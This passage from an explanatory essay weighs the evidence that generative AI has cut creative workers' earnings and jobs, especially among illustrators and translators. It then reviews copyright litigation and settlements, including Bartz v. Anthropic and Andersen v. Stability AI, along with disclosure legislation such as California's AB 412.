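Some creative workers have also lost commissions without losing income. In a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, 58 per cent of respondents had lost work to generative AI, but respondents also reported a 10 per cent rise in income over the year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). They may have found other jobs or raised their prices. Only a fifth of members replied, and the rise may not last because commissions were falling. AI may also reduce earnings without taking commissions, by lowering what a job pays. Publishers Weekly's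 *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* cites a British report in which 43 per cent of literary translators and 37 per cent of illustrators in the Society of Authors said AI had reduced their earnings, while only 36 per cent of the translators and 26 per cent of the illustrators reported cancelled or redirected commissions. Most of the illustrators did not say AI had reduced their earnings, so Merchant's illustrator with an unchanged income may not be unusual.

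The illustrators' own report warned against blaming AI for all their troubles, because the economy was weak and clients had been cutting creative budgets for years.

Evidence about what artists do avoids some of these problems. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese site where illustrators post their work, much of it about existing characters such as Pokémon. When AI images arrived, illustrators whose subjects drew the most AI images cut their uploads more than others did. A general slump would not easily explain that difference. These illustrators also avoided the tags used on AI images and began to draw a wider range of characters. But uploads don't measure sales, and many people post on Pixiv for pleasure.

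Pay data are less alarming. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* compares artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to generative AI, before and after it spread, assuming that their pay would otherwise have moved together. It finds no clear early collapse in earnings in the more exposed occupations, and some of its estimates are slightly positive. Its employment results are less stable. Average pay can stay steady while a trade shrinks, particularly if the worst-paid people leave first, so the paper is better evidence against a sudden fall in rates across the arts than against job losses.

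Adobe, which sells AI tools to designers, is even more optimistic. Its *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose over six months and concludes that AI is redistributing work rather than replacing it. Six months is a short period, and job postings don't include the small commissions that freelancers live on.

### Employment figures for translators

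The best study of translators' jobs, *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025), is mostly about an older technology, Google Translate. It compared local labour markets across the United States after the service became a phone app in 2010, and found that translator employment did worse where people used the app more. In an article for Convoco, the two economists estimated that the app led to about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than they would otherwise have expected.

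A simple comparison of cities could mislead, since a city might take up Google Translate for reasons that also affect its translators. The full paper, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, therefore adds an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much people use the app but affects translators' jobs only through that use. The result was in the same direction as the simple comparison.

The 28,000 are jobs that were never created, not jobs that people lost. ChatGPT was available for only the last thirteen months of the period, so the study provides little evidence about generative AI. It does support Merchant more generally, because Google Translate reduced demand for professional translators even though it was plainly worse than them in 2010.

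The later figures are worse. According to the Financial Times, translators' share of US employment has fallen almost 20 per cent from its peak, and their typical wage is now consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time. These data cover only employees. For freelancers, the newspaper cites the Oxford Internet Institute's index of online work, in which new translation projects on the major marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. That drop fits the accounts in Merchant's series in timing and trade, although some clients may have moved their projects elsewhere. The number of employed translators began falling about five years ago, before ChatGPT, so the later drop in online projects cannot explain the early part of that decline.

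### Hollywood's lost jobs

Job losses across the creative industries as a whole are large, but their cause is less clear. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, calculated that the United States had lost more than 200,000 creative jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of their jobs, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought comparable losses, and there is no general recession now.

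Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every branch of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment grows. The pattern is suggestive, but social media would also produce it, because watching amateur videos instead of television reduces demand for studios' work but not for concerts. He lists the shift to social media among the other causes of the job losses, along with Hollywood mergers and the movement of production abroad, and notes that newspapers and magazines had been shedding staff for decades. Media companies also keep quiet about their use of AI, partly to avoid a public backlash and partly to protect their copyrights, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies that use it most have cut the most jobs.

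AI was probably not the main cause of the losses in Hollywood at first, because the four years begin in 2022, around the release of ChatGPT and well before software could produce usable film footage. The strikes then stopped production for much of 2023. AI may account for more of the recent losses, which have accelerated, but nobody has measured its share.

Many of the film and television workers who lost these jobs had the union protections that the translators Merchant covers lack, but those protections don't help when a studio makes fewer productions.

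## Copyright lawsuits as a means of defending creative work

Freelancers who have no union contract may still own the copyright in their work. In a May 2023 Los Angeles Times column, Merchant listed copyright lawsuits among the ways to resist AI, alongside union action, industry-wide bans on AI-generated material and a refusal to accept that the technology is inevitable. He wrote that illustrators had been the most aggressive in confronting AI companies, which made sense to him because they had less organised power than screenwriters and perhaps more to lose.

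His example was a class action, a lawsuit in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Three illustrators had accused the companies behind the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion of training them on copyrighted pictures without permission. They also claimed that the generated images were derivative works, meaning new works based on existing ones, which need the copyright owner's consent. A developer has to copy a picture to train on it, so the copying is fairly easy to prove. To win a claim about a generated image, an artist usually has to show that it closely resembles a particular picture.

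*Andersen v. Stability AI* was the first copyright suit against generative AI companies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026). It is also one of the slowest. The artists filed it in January 2023, and it now includes copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, as well as trademark-law claims against Midjourney. Judge William Orrick has yet to decide whether the artists may represent a class, or whether he can settle any of the claims without a trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he has moved the hearing on both questions from November 2026 to February 2027, and then to 29 September 2027. The artists asked for the delays. The case will be more than four and a half years old by then. It still has no trial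 date and has not helped illustrators who have lost commissions in the meantime.

### Fair use and the first rulings

The AI companies' main defence is fair use, the US copyright rule that permits some uses of protected work without the owner's consent. A judge considers the purpose of the use, the kind of work copied, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Google won on this ground after scanning millions of library books to make them searchable.

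In January 2024 a Los Angeles Times technology column called fair use probably the strongest argument the AI companies had. Slashdot's *Can The AI Industry Continue To Avoid Paying for the Content* quoted the column without naming the columnist, but Merchant was the paper's technology columnist at the time, so the column is probably his. According to the column, OpenAI was reportedly seeking an exemption from British copyright rules because it could not operate without copyrighted material, and Marc Andreessen's investment firm had argued that AI companies would go broke if they had to pay royalties. These requests for special treatment resemble the exemptions that Merchant says Uber and the mill owners claimed.

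American judges first ruled on generative AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors had sued over the books used to train the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, and had bought and scanned millions more. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that Judge William Alsup found training on legally acquired books "quintessentially transformative" and therefore fair use. He ruled that fair use did not cover downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library. Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026) quotes Alsup's view that such piracy would infringe copyright even if a company used the copies for training and immediately discarded them.

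Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for the AI company. Meta had used pirated books too, but Chhabria treated the downloads as part of the training, which he found to be fair use. The 13 authors lost because they had not shown that Meta's models harmed the market for their books.

The two judges disagreed about whether competition from AI output, which is central to Merchant's complaint, counts as market harm. Alsup rejected that idea where the generated text does not itself infringe anyone's copyright. Chhabria thought that such competition could count, and described how other authors might prove it, as Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) warns against drawing broad conclusions from either ruling, because both are narrow and depend on their facts.

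Chhabria's approach would help some creative workers much more than others, because fair use concerns the market for a work that already exists. A novelist whose old books sell fewer copies because generated novels have flooded the shops could point to a loss in that market, and so could an illustrator who licenses finished pictures. But a copywriter usually loses next year's contract, which is for text that nobody has written yet. Copyright law gives the copywriter no claim to that contract, even if the software was trained on the copywriter's old advertisements.

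On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, the first appeal court to consider AI training and fair use, ruled against the AI company ROSS Intelligence. The start-up, which has since closed, had built a legal search tool using material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a case. The court held that they are protected by copyright and that ROSS had infringed it. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that nobody can own the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways.

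The ruling gives creative workers limited help. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" and stressed that it did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. ROSS used Westlaw's material to compete with Westlaw, while Claude and ChatGPT have far more general uses. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect to test the court's reasoning in the generative AI suits.

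The largest of these suits, which authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, are still pending. The judge, who had not yet set a hearing date, gave the parties until 6 November 2026 to file their final written arguments on whether he can decide the main questions without a trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

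### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic had won on training, but in August 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, whatever the owner lost. Alsup had let the three authors sue on behalf of a class covering 482,460 books, so the company could in theory have owed $72 billion. Even the minimum of $750 a book would have come to about $362 million.

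The settlement works out at $3,109 for each book on the list. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who approved it in July 2026, cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they wanted to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the final total for fees, expenses and reserves at about $122 million and reports that owners claimed 440,490 of the books. The money left by unclaimed books roughly offsets these deductions, so the payment for each claimed book should be about $3,127.

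A publisher that still holds the rights normally gets half the payout, which leaves the author $1,564, or $521 each for three co-authors. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million. In *#thiswritinglife*, Stabenow (2026) quotes a New York Times article in which some authors accuse their publishers of trying to take more of the payout than they should.

A book qualified for the settlement only if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate collections, it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and someone had registered it in time with the US Copyright Office. Authors own copyright without registering, and publishers do not always register a book for them. One author complained that a publisher had failed to register three of their books and would still take half the money for the two it did register. SFWA's *A Good Day for Writers*, a statement from an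 association of science fiction and fantasy writers, also discussed self-published authors and contributors to books with many authors. Merchant's 2023 column mentioned freelancers who were pressing the Copyright Office to make it easier to register their articles.

Most of the people in *AI Killed My Job* could not have claimed anything from the settlement for the work they described losing, because its list covered books and not magazine illustrations, advertising copy, subtitles or technical translations. Merchant appears to have written little about the settlement, though it is the largest sum that creative workers have won from an AI company.

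Anthropic must destroy the pirated libraries, but the agreement covers only its past conduct, and the company can keep the books it bought and scanned. If other judges follow Alsup, AI companies will be able to train on a book lawfully for the price of one copy. At $20 each, all 482,460 books would cost less than $10 million, before scanning costs. Folta, in *Never thought $1.5 billion was a small amount of money*, called the settlement a victory that "feels Pyrrhic". The settlement was a severe penalty for piracy, but it did not make AI companies pay for training on books, the use that authors most object to.

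### Style and ownership

In March 2025 a new version of ChatGPT let people turn their photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI largely encouraged the craze, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images highlight AI copyright concerns* (2025). Merchant responded with a post titled *OpenAI's Studio Ghibli meme factory is an insult to art itself*. The Daily Dot reported that on Bluesky he called it "profoundly depressing" to see the images promoting OpenAI's product, and an insult to the studio's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who detested AI animation. Max Read's *Studio Ghibli in the age of AI reproduction* quotes a passage in which an artist told Merchant that the most imitated styles end up feeling cheap through no fault of the originals.

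Copyright is a poor defence against this kind of harm because it protects particular works but does not expressly protect a style, as GZERO Media pointed out. Studio Ghibli could object if OpenAI had copied its films for training, but the outcome would again depend on fair use.

Greenhalgh (2025), in *OpenAI's viral Studio Ghibli moment highlights AI copyright concerns*, doubts that the law could let Studio Ghibli object without also shutting down fan art and parody. He dislikes generative AI but thinks "labor" is a more productive way to frame the problem. His objection is serious for illustrators, since many learned by imitating other people's work and some are paid to match a house style. If the law protected style, large studios would own the most valuable styles and could enforce their rights against freelancers as well as OpenAI.

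Ownership causes a similar difficulty, because under American law an employer normally owns what its employees create, and many freelancers sign their rights away. When Thomson Reuters defeated ROSS, the company's editors, who write its headnotes, gained nothing directly. Goldman (2025) reported that in May 2025 the New York Times agreed to license its journalism, recipes and sports coverage to Amazon for use in AI while it was suing OpenAI and Microsoft. A newspaper can collect such a fee and still cut its staff, and its journalists are entitled to a share only if their contracts provide for one. Studios own most of the scripts that members of the screenwriters' guild write, and the guild has still not settled its position on AI training.

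The studios and their artists may have different goals. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney for copyright infringement, and that a judge has ordered the studios to reveal some of their own use of AI. If the studios win, they could still train an image generator on their own films and employ fewer artists.

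### Leverage and disclosure

Lawsuits give scattered freelancers a way to act together. American antitrust law generally stops self-employed people from agreeing on their rates, but not from joining a class action. Charles Graeber, one of the three authors who sued Anthropic, said in NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that he was proud "a ragtag bunch of authors" had held together and got a meaningful sum. He also said the case had left him poorer because of jobs he had passed up. The judge had reduced the three authors' extra payments for leading the case from $50,000 each to $15,000.

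A settlement of this kind is much weaker than a union contract. It pays for what the company has already done, whereas the screenwriters' contract governs each new job. It influences future conduct mainly by making companies fear another suit. Wolters Kluwer expects some AI companies to buy licences they may not legally need to avoid that risk.

Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild sees licensing as a way for authors to set conditions as well as get paid. An author could allow training but forbid the software to produce sequels. Kazi admitted that such deals are still rare because the big AI companies are fighting over training in court. Andrea Bartz, the author for whom the Anthropic case is named, told NPR that the software was being used "to essentially try to put us out of a job". A licence fee would compensate her for the training, but it would have to be very large to make up for losing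 her living.

Suing can also force a company to reveal what it trained on. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a judge approved an arrangement in September 2026 requiring Midjourney to copy all the images and video used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. Illustrators cannot simply look there to find out whether Midjourney used their pictures.

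California's Assembly Bill 412 would have required developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted material in their training data and let copyright owners find out whether their work was included, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026). Merchant attended a packed hearing on the bill at Stanford on 8 December 2025. In *There has to be a way* (2025), he wrote that it promised artists "a sliver of leverage" over the AI companies. Many of the artists saw it as a first step towards consent, credit and compensation. He also compared OpenAI's lobbying to that of Exxon, which nominally supported a carbon tax while opposing emissions limits that had a chance of becoming law.

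According to a news report on the California Senate website, technology companies objected that copyrighted works are hard to identify in training data and that publishing the data could expose trade secrets. The digital rights group EFF argued instead that the bill would burden small developers with paperwork and lawsuits, and so strengthen the giant AI companies. Merchant cannot easily dismiss this argument, because he also wants to break up the power of a few technology firms. Licensing raises the same problem, since the richest companies can best afford to pay. But without some duty to disclose, a freelancer may never learn that she has a claim.

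A Senate committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 412* (2026), and it did not become law in the 2025–26 session.
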